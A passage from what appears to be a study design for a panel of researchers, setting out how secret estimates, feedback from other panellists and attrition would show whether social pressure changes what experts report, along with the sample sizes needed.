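The secret final estimates help to show whether the audience changed what researchers believed or only what they reported. If the named researchers who saw no feedback also say 14% in secret, they had been misreporting their views. If they still say 20%, the audience probably affected how they read the evidence, or they came to believe what they had said. Stage 6 tests the effect of feedback. If people who saw the panel's estimates move closer together than the others but forecast the year's events no better, they probably conformed more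 than they learned.

Detecting an audience effect of this size takes about 125 people from each community, so the organisers would have to recruit about 160 from each if about a fifth drop out, as happened in the MIT study. They can vary both the audience and the feedback in the same panel without recruiting twice as many people, because each comparison uses everyone. Detecting whether the two interact would take a much larger panel.

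Organisers should record who leaves and when. If more people quit after learning that their names will appear, their departure is a sign of social pressure, but it also makes the remaining named participants look bolder than their colleagues. People with the most to lose may refuse to join at all, and the panel's results would then understate the pressure on the community as a whole.
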